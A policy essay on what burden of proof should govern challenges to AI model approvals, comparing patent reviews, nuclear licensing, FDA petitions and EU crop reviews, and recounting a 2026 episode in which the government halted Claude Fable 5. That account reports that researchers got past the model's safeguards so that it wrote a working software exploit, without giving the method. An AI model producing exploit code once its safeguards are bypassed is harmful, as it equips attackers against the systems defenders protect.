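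Revoking an approval both removes a model and warns other developers. Kaplow classes licence revocation as a mixed case, in which the right standard of proof depends on both effects. For AI, the standard should vary with the grounds for the petition. A developer can choose whether to report a failed test, so the prospect of losing an approval over false evidence could strongly encourage honesty and would discourage little that is useful. This favours a low standard. But if a stranger invents a new jailbreak a year after the approval, the developer may not have been able to prevent it. A low standard would then deter less, and might lead some developers to delay useful models or release them only abroad.

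A low standard could also discourage testing, because a developer that expects petitioners to use every bad result against it may run fewer tests and keep fewer records. The rule about missing evidence would counter this by making a gap in the file hurt the developer as much as a bad result.

Chilling and mistaken revocations also affect different projects. Developers discouraged by the risk of losing an approval first abandon the projects from which they expect to gain least. A tribunal, however, may wrongly revoke the approval of any model whose evidence happens to look bad, including a very valuable one. Mistaken revocations would therefore tend to do more damage than chilling for the same number of safe models lost.

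Kaplow gives another reason for a high standard: it makes it harder for a government to use the law against its opponents. The Cato Institute fears this kind of misuse, in which officials would punish AI companies that were out of political favour. But a high standard would protect careless developers along with unpopular ones, and Kaplow acknowledges that it is hard to tell in advance which cases need the protection. Drawing panels by lot would address political misuse more directly.

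None of this gives a numerical value for the burden of proof. Kaplow calls the analysis preliminary and says that the relevant effects vary widely and are hard to measure. AI approvals are very rare, and nobody has measured these effects for them.

### The fight over raising the patent standard

Patent owners have urged Congress for years to raise IPR's standard of proof. On 1 May 2025, Senators Coons, Tillis, Durbin and Hirono reintroduced the PREVAIL Act, which Fish & Richardson's *The PREVAIL Act Is Back* describes as substantively unchanged from the original July 2023 bill. The Act would require the Board to presume that a patent is valid, as courts do, and to cancel a claim only on clear and convincing evidence. GovInfo's *PREVAIL Act* (2025) records that the bill and its House companion went to the judiciary committees the day they were introduced. Neither has become law.

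Supporters mainly want the Board and the courts to agree. Innovation Alliance's *The PREVAIL Act Restores Fairness to the PTAB* (2026) attributes inconsistent results to the different standards. Supporters have in mind cases like the podcasting patent, which survived a jury and then lost before the Board.

Vishnubhakat's *Toward the Substitutionary Promise of PTAB Review* (2024) gives the most developed version of the argument. Congress created IPR as a cheaper substitute for a trial, but Vishnubhakat reports that courts also rule on the validity of 24.5 per cent of the patents that reach a final decision at the Board. In 77.4 per cent of those cases, the court ruled first. So a court has already ruled on the validity of about 19 per cent of the patents that the Board decides.

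Vishnubhakat traces much of this to an imbalance between the two standards. If the Board rules first and upholds a patent, a court hearing the same evidence must agree, because a challenger that could not meet the Board's lower standard cannot meet the court's higher one. If the Board cancels the patent, its decision is conclusive, even if a court would have upheld the patent. If a court rules first and upholds the patent, the Board can still cancel it. A company that has lost in court therefore has a good reason to try again at the Board.

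According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents reply that a court should defer to the patent office, but the office need not defer to its own decisions. The bill partly follows this reasoning. When a patent owner proposes a substitute claim during a review, the challenger would still need only a preponderance of the evidence to defeat it, presumably because no examiner has approved it yet.

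Vishnubhakat rejects lowering the courts' standard to match the Board's. In *Microsoft v. i4i*, the Supreme Court relied on nearly a century of decisions that treated a preponderance as too weak a basis for cancelling a patent. But the Court was interpreting an older statute, and Congress was free to choose a different standard for IPR. Vishnubhakat's stronger argument is that deciding the same dispute twice is wasteful, and Congress could reduce that waste without raising the Board's standard, by limiting repeat challenges from companies that have already lost in court.

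Patent owners also argue that easy cancellation discourages investment. C4IP cites research finding that startups that won a first patent had 55 per cent higher employment growth after five years than similar applicants that did not. This is evidence of a patent's value to a young company, but it doesn't show how much of that value the Board's lower standard removes. Jenner & Block's *PREVAIL Act Advances to the Senate*, written about the earlier version of the bill, reports that critics think the changes would restrict the Board's reviews too much.

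The consistency argument would have little force for AI approvals, because a petition could be the only way to contest them, with no court applying a stricter standard to the same question. The opponents' reply also applies to AI, since a panel with its own technical members has no obvious need for extra proof before it corrects the regulator. In the invented example above, raising the standard from 50 to 75 per cent would save about one safe model from revocation and leave two more unsafe ones approved. That would be worthwhile only if wrongly revoking one approval did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as leaving one unsafe model in use.

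## What low and high burdens have done in practice

Petitioners usually win when the Board issues a final decision, but most petitions end without one. In the fiscal year to September 2025, the Board found at least one claim unpatentable in 325 of 387 final decisions, or 84 per cent. Those 325 decisions were 22 per cent of the 1,470 petitions that ended that year, including a few for post-grant review, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics 2025 End of Year Outcome Roundup* (2025).

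### How often petitioners win

The table adds 2023 figures from the Congressional Research Service and the newest figures from USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026).

| Outcome | October 2022 to September 2023 | October 2024 to September 2025 | October 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions resolved | 1,327 | 1,470 | 875 |
| No review opened | 28% | 44% | 52% |
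| Settled | 30% | 25% | 13% |
| Final decision: all claims unpatentable | 26% | 17% | 17% |
| Final decision: some claims unpatentable | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Final decision: no claims unpatentable | 7% | 4% | 6% |
| Ended in another way | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Petitioner's full or partial wins, as a share of final decisions | 83% | 84% | 80% |

The 84 per cent figure covers only the cases left after the patent office has turned away petitions that look weak or that the Director refuses for other reasons, and after many of the remaining disputes have settled. A company deciding whether to file should look instead at the share of all petitions that succeed, because it doesn't yet know whether the office will open a review.

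Petitioners do slightly better when results are counted by patent, because several petitions can attack the same patent and only one has to succeed. In fiscal 2025, 308 of the 1,234 patents involved, or 25 per cent, had at least one claim found unpatentable. Of the 22,524 claims that petitioners challenged, 22 per cent were found unpatentable. In the six months to March 2026, the figures were 23 per cent of patents and 19 per cent of challenged claims.

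These lower figures leave out some successes for petitioners. A petitioner that settles for a cheap licence may have got all it wanted. Patent owners also voluntarily gave up 1,187 challenged claims in fiscal 2025.

The refusals in the table's last column are recent, but most of the final decisions come from reviews that began before the Director started refusing so many petitions in 2025. A final decision usually comes about a year after the review opens, so it will take another year or so to see whether the stricter screening has changed petitioners' success rate in final decisions.

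### Why the courts are hard to compare

One well-known study of decisions from 2009 to 2013 found that courts held patents invalid in 42.4 per cent of cases. Compared with 84 per cent, that figure suggests that the lower standard of proof doubles a challenger's chances. The law professors who wrote with Public Citizen disagree. They count 5,181 full or partial wins for challengers in 11,511 completed proceedings since IPR began, or 45 per cent, and call the Board's results "indistinguishable" from the courts'. Excluding partial wins, their figure is 40 per cent.

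Neither comparison isolates the effect of the standard of proof. The 84 per cent figure omits cases the Board screened out, and the 45 per cent figure includes refusals that may have had nothing to do with the petition's strength. A challenger in court can use grounds that IPR excludes, and often has to persuade a jury instead of three technically trained judges. Until late 2018, the Board also read patent claims more broadly than courts did.

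Settlements also hide the effect of the standard. George Priest and Benjamin Klein theorized in 1984 that disputes with an obvious winner settle, so only the close ones reach a decision. If Congress lowered the standard, owners of weak patents would settle sooner, and the challengers' success rate in the remaining cases might hardly change.

One earlier study found almost no change in how often challengers won with evidence that the patent office had never seen. They won 32 per cent of the time between 1966 and 1982, when courts applied the lower standard to such evidence, and 34 per cent between 2008 and 2010, when courts applied the higher one. But juries had become far more common in the meantime, trying under 3 per cent of patent cases in the late 1960s and 59 per cent in the late 1990s.

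Appeals are a better test of whether the Board is careless. Research cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the Federal Circuit upheld more than 90 per cent of IPR decisions. On questions of validity, it reversed the Board outright 4.8 per cent of the time and trial courts 12.1 per cent of the time. But the Federal Circuit reviews whether the Board properly applied the lower standard, so it would uphold a careful decision even if a higher standard would have been better policy.

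### One patent, three instructions

In *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Schwartz and Seaman (2013) avoided these problems by giving everyone the same case and changing only the standard of proof. In November 2011 they recruited 500 jury-eligible American adults through a website that pays people for small tasks. Each read about a page on a disputed patent for a three-layer golf ball. The case was close, and was based on a real dispute in which two juries had reached opposite conclusions.

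The examiner in the story had never seen the most similar earlier patent. Participants read both sides' arguments and then received one of three instructions at random. Following the Supreme Court's suggestion in *Microsoft v. i4i*, the second instruction stated the higher standard but added that the challenger's burden was easier to meet because the examiner had not considered that earlier patent.

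| Instruction | Participants | Found the patent invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and convincing evidence | 166 | 27.1% |
| Clear and convincing evidence, with the added sentence | 172 | 43.6% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 162 | 38.3% |

Lowering the standard raised the rate of invalidity by 11 percentage points, and adding the sentence raised it by 16. Both increases were statistically significant. The difference between them was small enough to be due to chance, so the added sentence may have given Microsoft much of what the Court denied it.

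The result is open to doubt. A pilot with 150 new law students found no effect, though the sample was small and the researchers could not explain the finding. In *Jurors' Use of Standards of Proof in Decisions about Punitive Damages*, Woody and Greene (2012) gave people summaries of two injury trials and found that they were just as likely to hold the defendant liable under the criminal standard as under a preponderance standard. Stating the standard as a number made little difference. Participants in the golf-ball study also spent an average of 17 minutes on the task and never discussed the case with other jurors.

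Expert judges who apply a standard every week might follow it more closely than these volunteers did. Still, the experiment is a good reason to specify in an AI law how the tribunal should treat evidence that the regulator never saw, since the one sentence about such evidence had at least as much effect as changing the standard. A high standard may also change what people argue. The legal scholar Jeremy Bock notes that companies accused of infringement may prefer to argue that they did not infringe, because proving the patent invalid is harder.

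### Whether inter partes review saved money

A review saves money only if it replaces a trial. Most IPR petitioners are also fighting the patent in court, so a review that changes nothing there is an extra expense. C4IP puts the cost of defending a review up to the hearing at $350,000. If the petitioner spends the same and a trial would cost each side $2 million, reviews save money overall when they prevent a trial in more than 17.5 per cent of cases.

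In fiscal 2025, petitioners defeated every claim under review in 17 per cent of petitions, and another 25 per cent settled. IPR therefore probably saves money on average, unless nearly all the settled disputes would have settled anyway. Refused petitions cost less than $350,000, which makes a saving more likely.

The savings aren't shared equally. C4IP cites a survey in which four in ten practitioners said that filing a petition costs less than defending against one, with a median estimate of 77 per cent of the defence cost. The rest thought the costs were about the same. C4IP also cites a 2015 study which found that small businesses, inventors and similar applicants had originally obtained 30 per cent of the patents challenged in IPR, compared with 16 per cent of similar unchallenged patents. That doesn't prove that petitioners target small companies, because a small company may have sold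 its patent to a firm that sues people. C4IP replies that the chance to sell a patent helps attract investors.

The evidence on investment is just as incomplete. The professors cite a 2024 study by Christian Helmers and Brian Love, which found that the Board increased research spending and patent filings by publicly traded companies. Love also signed the letter. Large listed companies often file petitions, so one would expect them to benefit, but a start-up with one patent could lose investors even while those companies spent more. C4IP's start-up figures don't measure IPR's effect, and no study that either camp cites separates the effect of the standard of proof from that of a cheaper procedure.

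### Nuclear licensing after 1989

Congress made it fairly easy to begin a patent challenge but left the challenger with the burden of proof at the end. US nuclear licensing has moved towards the reverse. An outsider must produce evidence early to get a hearing, but the company seeking the licence then has to prove that its plan meets the safety rules.

Getting a hearing on a reactor license used to be easy. An outsider had to state each objection, called a contention, with "reasonable specificity" and give a basis for it, but did not have to produce evidence. In *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says people could meet this test by copying contentions from another reactor's case. Opponents of the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina proposed about 500 contentions. The licensing board admitted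 60, and after two years of negotiation the parties litigated about ten.

Congress was already worried about delay. Reactors that entered licensing in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to start commercial operation, and analysts expected those that entered in 1970 to take more than 12 years. Hearings were only part of the cause, since those years include construction, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island raised many new safety questions.

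The low threshold also let in at least one challenge that raised a serious problem. In January 1984 a board refused an operating licence to the Byron plant in Illinois because the owner could not settle doubts that local groups had raised about the quality of contractors' work. The board approved the plant that October, after more inspections and another hearing.

In June 1989 the commissioners voted 5–0 to raise the threshold. The final rule, attached to *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1989), required a challenger to state the facts or expert opinion behind each contention, name its sources, and show a genuine dispute with the application on a point of law or fact. Public-interest groups and some state and local governments objected that challengers would need their evidence before they could use the hearing to obtain it, and that this in effect moved the burden of proof to them. The commission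 replied that a single fact or expert opinion could be enough. A challenger who thought the application had left something out only had to explain why that mattered.

A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1990. The threshold is now a real obstacle. When opponents challenged the renewal of the licence for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, a board admitted one of their contentions, about how the owner would detect corrosion in a safety structure, and rejected several others. After a hearing, the board decided that the admitted contention was wrong.

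It is harder to say how much time the rule saved. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors in 1978, so for years afterwards most contested cases were about existing plants. The industry still worries about hearings. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) lists the rules for admitting contentions among the choices that lengthen licensing. Under a proposal from the NRC (2026), contested hearings would generally finish within 8 to 14 months.

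An idea the commission rejected in the 1980s would suit AI better. B. Paul Cotter, the chief judge of the licensing boards, said many of the arguments over contentions arose because challengers had to file them when the company applied, long before the NRC staff had written their safety evaluation. He wanted the deadline moved close to when the evaluation was published. A petition against an AI approval would come after the regulator had given its reasons, so the tribunal could fairly ask for a specific objection backed by some evidence, if the petitioner had been able to read the file.

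### Petitions that delayed generic drugs

A citizen petition to the FDA costs nothing to file, and before 2007 it could be valuable to a drug's original manufacturer even if it was certain to fail. The agency often held back a generic drug until it had answered the objections in the petition, and each month of delay gave the original manufacturer another month without a competitor. For a drug with sales of $1 billion a year, a month's sales are about $83 million.

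ViroPharma, the maker of the antibiotic Vancocin, filed its first petition in March 2006. Over the next six years it made 43 submissions to the FDA and brought three court cases, according to the Federal Trade Commission. In April 2012 the FDA rejected the petition and approved three generic versions the same day. The commission sued in 2017, but the courts dismissed the case because the conduct had ended years earlier and the company was not about to repeat it.

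Congress had tried to stop this in 2007 by adding section 505(q) to the drug law. The FDA may no longer delay approval of a generic because of a petition unless necessary to protect public health. It must answer the petition within 150 days, reduced from 180 in 2012. Petitioners must certify when they learned of the information they rely on and who is paying them. The FDA can reject a petition at once if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

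The FDA continued to receive petitions. The legal scholars Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found that, of the petitions covered by section 505(q) between 2011 and 2015, makers of brand-name drugs filed 92 per cent and the FDA granted only 8 per cent. The FDA has told Congress that petitions now delay few approvals, but that they still take up staff time and the law may not be discouraging bad ones.

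A high failure rate like this one doesn't prove that the standard is too high or too low, because many of the petitioners never needed to win. A stricter standard of proof would have done little to deter ViroPharma while delay was so profitable. The short-seller Kyle Bass had a similar incentive. For AI approvals, rules about what happens while a petition is pending may therefore do more than the burden of proof to discourage such petitions from rivals.

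### Serious doubts about modified crops

The European Union lets environmental groups ask the European Commission to review its own decision to authorise a genetically modified product. The group needs evidence substantial enough to raise "serious doubts" about the lawfulness of the decision, but does not have to prove that the product is dangerous. This standard sounds easier to meet than a preponderance of the evidence, because a person can seriously doubt a conclusion that is probably right.

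Challengers still seldom succeed. In June 2012 the Commission authorised a soybean that Monsanto had modified to resist insects and a weedkiller. Testbiotech, a German non-profit, and two other groups asked for a review, arguing among other things that the EU's food safety agency had not properly assessed toxic effects and allergies. The Commission rejected the request in January 2013. The EU's General Court upheld the rejection in 2016, and the EU's highest court dismissed Testbiotech's appeal in September 2019, more than seven years after the authorisation.

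In 2018 Testbiotech won a ruling about other modified soybeans, for which the Commission had refused to consider health arguments, but the ruling only required the Commission to consider them. No request of this kind is publicly known to have ended an authorisation.

The lenient wording of the standard did little to help Testbiotech because other parts of the process favoured the Commission. The Commission reviews a group's doubts about its own authorisation, and the courts then give it wide discretion on scientific questions and look mainly for obvious errors. The authorisations may also have been sound, in which case a low success rate is desirable. Since 2021 a group has had eight weeks instead of six to file its request, and the Commission must normally reply within 16 weeks after that. These changes make the process more convenient, but the same bodies still decide.

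### How developers respond to a stricter approval

Nobody has observed how AI developers behave when outsiders can easily overturn an approval. Two general economic models of approval give some idea of what to expect, though neither includes an outsider who can reopen the decision.

Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) describes a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The company can submit the product, give up, or run another experiment whose result everyone sees. If the company submits the product, the regulator approves or rejects it. A stricter rule therefore changes both how the regulator treats applications and which products companies submit. If the number of bad approvals falls, the regulator may have become better at spotting bad products, or companies may have stopped submitting them.

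Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2019) models a company that pays for research a little at a time. Each result makes the product look better or worse. The company stops when the evidence is good enough for approval, or gives up when success looks too unlikely to justify the cost. A regulator that commits to a higher standard gets more research from companies that continue, but makes others give up sooner.

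A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Let p be the probability at the start that a model is safe, A the probability needed for approval, and B the probability at which the developer gives up. Honest evidence can't raise or lower the probability on average, so if q is the chance of reaching approval,

p = q × A + (1 − q) × B

and therefore

q = (p − B) / (A − B)

Now take 100 models, each with a 50 per cent chance of being safe:

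| | Approval at 90%, developer gives up at 20% | Approval at 95%, developer gives up at 20% | Approval at 95%, developer gives up at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models approved | 43 | 40 | 31 |
| Unsafe models approved | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Safe models abandoned | 11 | 12 | 21 |

Raising the approval standard from 90 to 95 per cent more than halves the number of unsafe approvals and loses fewer than one extra safe model, provided developers keep testing for as long as before. If they also give up sooner, the public loses about nine more safe models and avoids only half an unsafe one. A low burden on petitioners could lead developers to seek stronger evidence so that they can keep their approvals, but it could also lead them to give up sooner, because an approval they might soon lose would be worth less to them. Cheap access to good tests would make them less likely to give up.

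### What might happen to AI approvals

The table separates what people have observed in other fields from what is only an inference about AI.

| Possible response | Observed elsewhere | Inferred for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Longer records | US environmental impact statements, which opponents often challenge in court, averaged 661 pages between 2013 and 2018 | The regulator would cite more tests and answer more objections in advance |
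| Slower decisions | Those statements took an average of four and a half years, and the FDA held back generics while it answered petitions | The regulator would approve later, to avoid a defeat |
| Narrower conditions | Patent owners facing a review sometimes offer narrower claims | The regulator would approve only the uses that the tests covered |
| Better evidence | Drug companies pay for large trials because approval depends on them | Developers would run more attempts and longer tests |
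| Internal use | Little direct evidence | Developers would keep some models for their own staff |
| Launch elsewhere | In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold new models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation | Developers would release first in countries with no petition route |

The environmental figures are weak evidence, because large projects need long studies even if nobody sues. Still, they suggest a problem for a tribunal that wants short cases. If the regulator responds to petitions by writing a 600-page approval, outsiders will find it harder to read, and each extra finding may contain another mistake to contest.

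An official could also make approvals vaguer so that petitioners have nothing to test. If an approval lacks a testable finding on any safety requirement, the law should therefore treat that as a defect in itself, which a petitioner can prove by pointing out the omission.

Narrower conditions would often be an improvement. If the regulator of the fictional Heron 4 had tested only four-hour attacks and expected its approval to be easy to challenge, it would probably have limited sessions to four hours from the start. Customers would have gone without some useful features until the developer ran a longer test.

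Better evidence from ordinary capability tests could cost very little. To show with the usual 95 per cent confidence that a model succeeds at an attack less than 5 per cent of the time, a developer needs 59 failed attempts in a row (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). For a limit of 1 per cent, it needs 299. A developer that now stops at 16 could often do the rest in a few days. Tests with human participants, such as those measuring whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, cost far more, and developers would be more likely to drop a model than repeat such a test.

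A safety regulator would worry most about developers responding by keeping models inside the company. If the law requires approval only for release, a developer can avoid petitions by using its strongest model for its own research, where fewer outsiders can find faults in it. The public would be safe from misuse by customers, but would still face the risk that the model escapes control or is stolen. Salvador's scheme would close much of this gap, because it requires permission before training starts. Outsiders could contest that permission too, although at that stage they could dispute only the developer's predictions.

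The United States is too large a market for most developers to give up for long by launching only abroad, and a model that anyone can download will reach Americans wherever its developer releases it. Developers are more likely to launch abroad first and delay the American release by some months while they see whether anyone finds a fault. American customers would go without the model during that time, but the American regulator would then have evidence from real use that it could not have had before the launch.

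## Deciding whether the model stays in use during a challenge

A patent stays in force throughout an inter partes review and any appeals. Personal Audio kept its podcasting patent for more than three years after the Board ruled against it. The harm from such a delay is mostly financial, and courts can often undo it afterwards, as they did for CBS when the appeals in EFF's case ended.

Whether a model stays in use during a challenge may matter more than who wins, because an unsafe model might do irreversible harm before the decision and a safe model loses its value quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and by September it had released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. A challenge to the February model that took as long as EFF's would end in August 2027, when few people would care about the result.

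### Three rules for the waiting period

Under an automatic stay, filing a challenge suspends the approval. US law applies this rule to colour additives in food. If someone who would be harmed by an approval files a proper objection, the disputed part has no effect until the FDA has dealt with the objection. Similarly, under a 1984 law, a brand-name drug maker that promptly sues a generic competitor for patent infringement can block the FDA's final approval of the generic for up to 30 months, unless a court rules sooner. Some companies listed extra patents to start a second or third stay, until Congress limited them to one per generic application in 2003. An automatic stay on AI approvals would let a laboratory suspend the approval of a rival's model by paying a filing fee and submitting a challenge.

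If the approval remains in force during a challenge, as a patent does in IPR, the developer has a strong incentive to prolong the case, because it can sell the model until the case ends. A good petition could then succeed only after the accident it was meant to prevent.

The third rule would grant a stay, suspending use of the model during the challenge, only if the challenger separately shows urgency. Federal courts use a version of this rule when they decide whether to suspend a government decision during an appeal. They ask how likely the challenger is to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how a stay would affect others, and where the public interest lies. An AI tribunal would have to consider harm to the public in place of harm to the challenger, because a challenger worried about a catastrophe usually has no injury of its own.

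The cost rule for revocation explains why urgency needs its own test. Let d be the daily loss from suspending a safe model, h the expected daily harm from leaving an unsafe one in use, and p the probability that the model is unsafe. If suspension removes the danger completely, it is worthwhile when

p > d / (d + h)

Suppose, as before, that an unsafe model has a 2 per cent chance of doing $20 billion of damage, an expected harm of $400 million, and that suspending a safe model costs $5 million a day. If the danger is spread evenly over 400 days, h is $1 million, and the tribunal should suspend the model only if the probability that it is unsafe is above 83 per cent. If criminals already have a working attack and all the danger falls in the next 20 days, h is $20 million and the threshold drops to 20 per cent. The tribunal can therefore be right to suspend one model during a challenge and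 leave another in use, even if the evidence against both is equally strong.

### Aspartame, 1974 to 1981

In July 1974, the FDA approved aspartame for dry foods at the request of its maker, the drug company G. D. Searle. Two outsiders objected, as the federal appeals court recounted in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young*. The neuroscientist John Olney argued that one component, aspartic acid, could cause brain lesions and hormonal disorders, putting infants and children at risk. The lawyer James Turner argued that another component, phenylalanine, could cause intellectual disability. The FDA granted them a hearing, and both sides agreed to have a board of three scientists preside instead of the usual judge.

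The objections did not automatically suspend the approval, because the rule for colour additives doesn't apply to sweeteners. The FDA could have suspended it as soon as someone asked for a hearing, but waited more than a year. LegiStorm's *Regulation of the Food Additive Aspartame* (1976) summarises a report on the case, in which Congress's auditors examined whether the FDA could lawfully leave an approval in force once scientific evidence had raised questions about safety. The FDA's food scientists had reviewed the objections and still thought the approved uses were safe.

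The FDA changed its mind because of doubts about other Searle products. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, appointed a task force after learning that independent animal studies conflicted with Searle's reports on two of its medicines, according to UPI (1987). The task force found Searle's research practices so poor that the results were unreliable. The FDA suspended the approval on 5 December 1975 and put off the scientists' hearing until auditors had checked the aspartame studies.

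The audit covered 15 studies and checked only whether Searle had carried out the tests and reported them truthfully, according to the copy of the appeals court's ruling on Law.co. It did not assess the tests' design or Searle's conclusions. The board of scientists did not meet until early 1980, when it advised against approval because Searle, which had the burden of proof, had not ruled out brain tumours in rats.

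Arthur Hull Hayes, who became commissioner in 1981, reached the opposite conclusion about the tumours. He relied partly on a further study from Japan, according to an FDA statement republished by Diabetic Gourmet. His final decision appeared in FDA's *Aspartame* (1981) on 24 July. Congress's auditors later concluded in GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987) that the agency had adequately followed its approval process.

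Olney and Turner were right to want the approval reviewed, though neither of their main claims succeeded. The suspension was defensible too, because an approval based on unreliable studies gives the public very little information. But it lasted more than five and a half years. Nobody had set a deadline for the audit or the board, and the FDA lost nothing by waiting. The sweetener was still worth selling when the suspension ended in 1981, but a frontier model would be worthless after that long.

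### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Nobody had formally approved either one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

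Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At 5:21 pm on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed the government's permission to let any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

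The company's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day with a new filter.

Officials say they tried persuasion first. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Fortune (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that a US official later said the government had run its own tests, and that CAISI and the National Security Agency had rejected Anthropic's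 first changes as inadequate.

Anthropic's account differs even on the timing. A source at the company told Axios that it got the first call at 1 pm on Friday and was given 90 minutes to take the models down, without an explanation of the threat. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's method got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. The company still trained a filter that blocks the method more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter also stops harmless coding requests more often.

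Anthropic did not object to the power itself, and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, said that the researchers had asked Fable the kinds of questions that defenders normally ask. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The lawyer Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written export controls with publicly available AI services in mind. The Center for American Progress accepts that the intervention may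 have been legitimate, but objects mainly to the secrecy and lack of safeguards. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, was less sympathetic to Anthropic, pointing out that it had spent months telling everyone how dangerous Mythos was.

The public still can't tell who was right about the danger, because the government has not published its tests. A petition procedure would have produced a record:

| Step in a petition procedure | What happened in June 2026 |
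|---|---|
| A written challenge to a stated finding | Amazon wrote a report, but there was no approval with findings to challenge |
| A published test of what is too dangerous | None |
| Time for the developer to answer | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account |
| A decision by people with no part in the dispute | The Commerce Secretary decided, at the president's direction |
| The narrowest restriction that would work | A ban on foreign users that shut out everyone |
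| Public reasons | None. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* could only infer which law the government had used |
| A deadline for reconsidering | None |
| An appeal | Private negotiations |

Comparing Fable with other models would have been the most useful of the missing steps. If a small, widely available model can write the same exploit, withdrawing Fable does little to protect anyone. An independent tester could have checked over the weekend whether such a model can.

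The government acted quickly, though, about a day after Jassy's call. It settled 18 days later, when an IPR panel would still have been waiting for the patent owner's first response.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would replace this sort of improvisation with a two-stage process. The Secretary of Commerce could use it to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

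The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger was too imminent to wait, the Secretary could skip this step but would have to explain why in writing. The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days.

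To go further, the Secretary would need a written finding with facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it without limit but must make a new finding each time. Every order must state what would end it and, where a repair is possible, what the developer should do. A developer that thinks it has met those terms can ask for release and must get an answer within 14 days.

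At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase. Federal agencies use the same standard to suspend contractors suspected of misconduct, and there it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than a preponderance of the evidence. A low standard makes sense for a 45-day pause but is harder to justify for an order that the Secretary can keep renewing. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would judge it.

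No court could review a provisional order until a final one had followed, except on constitutional claims. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but suing would not suspend it. If the Secretary had used this procedure against Fable, the 18-day episode would have ended before an ordinary lawsuit could begin. Anthropic would at least have received a statement of the risk and a list of conditions for release. However, its best argument might have carried less weight, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can find elsewhere, but not information available only from other AI models.

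Only the Secretary can issue an order. IVOs and members of the public can report a danger but have no right to a decision, so if the Secretary does nothing, they have no order to contest. The public might not hear of a provisional order, because the Secretary is only required to publish final ones. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that Baeza Garcia (2026) describes in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, would also authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models.

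The Energy Department's power to order a power plant to run in an emergency shows how temporary orders can become long ones. Some of these orders have lasted hours and others, after extensions, more than a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. But outsiders can ask the department to reconsider. In 2026, a group of public interest organizations requested a rehearing and a stay of an order about a plant in Florida.

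The bill would also let federal bodies restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order, unless another law expressly referred to that section. A law adding a petition route would need to include such a reference. Otherwise, its tribunal could only make recommendations in the most dangerous cases.

### Remedies short of withdrawal

A tribunal that can only uphold or revoke an approval will hesitate to act on a real but limited fault. The July bill avoids this by letting the Secretary restrict a model for particular users, purposes or means of access. A tribunal could use the same range for temporary restrictions and final decisions:

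| Remedy | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A new test by a fixed date | The regulator's test was too short or too small | Staff time |
| A new condition, such as a limit on session length | The danger comes from one way of using the model | Some customers lose a feature |
| A stronger safeguard | A jailbreak gets past the existing one | The model refuses more harmless requests |
| Access only for approved users | Defenders need a capability that criminals would misuse | Someone has to choose the users |
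| Suspension | Nothing narrower removes the danger | Everyone loses the model |

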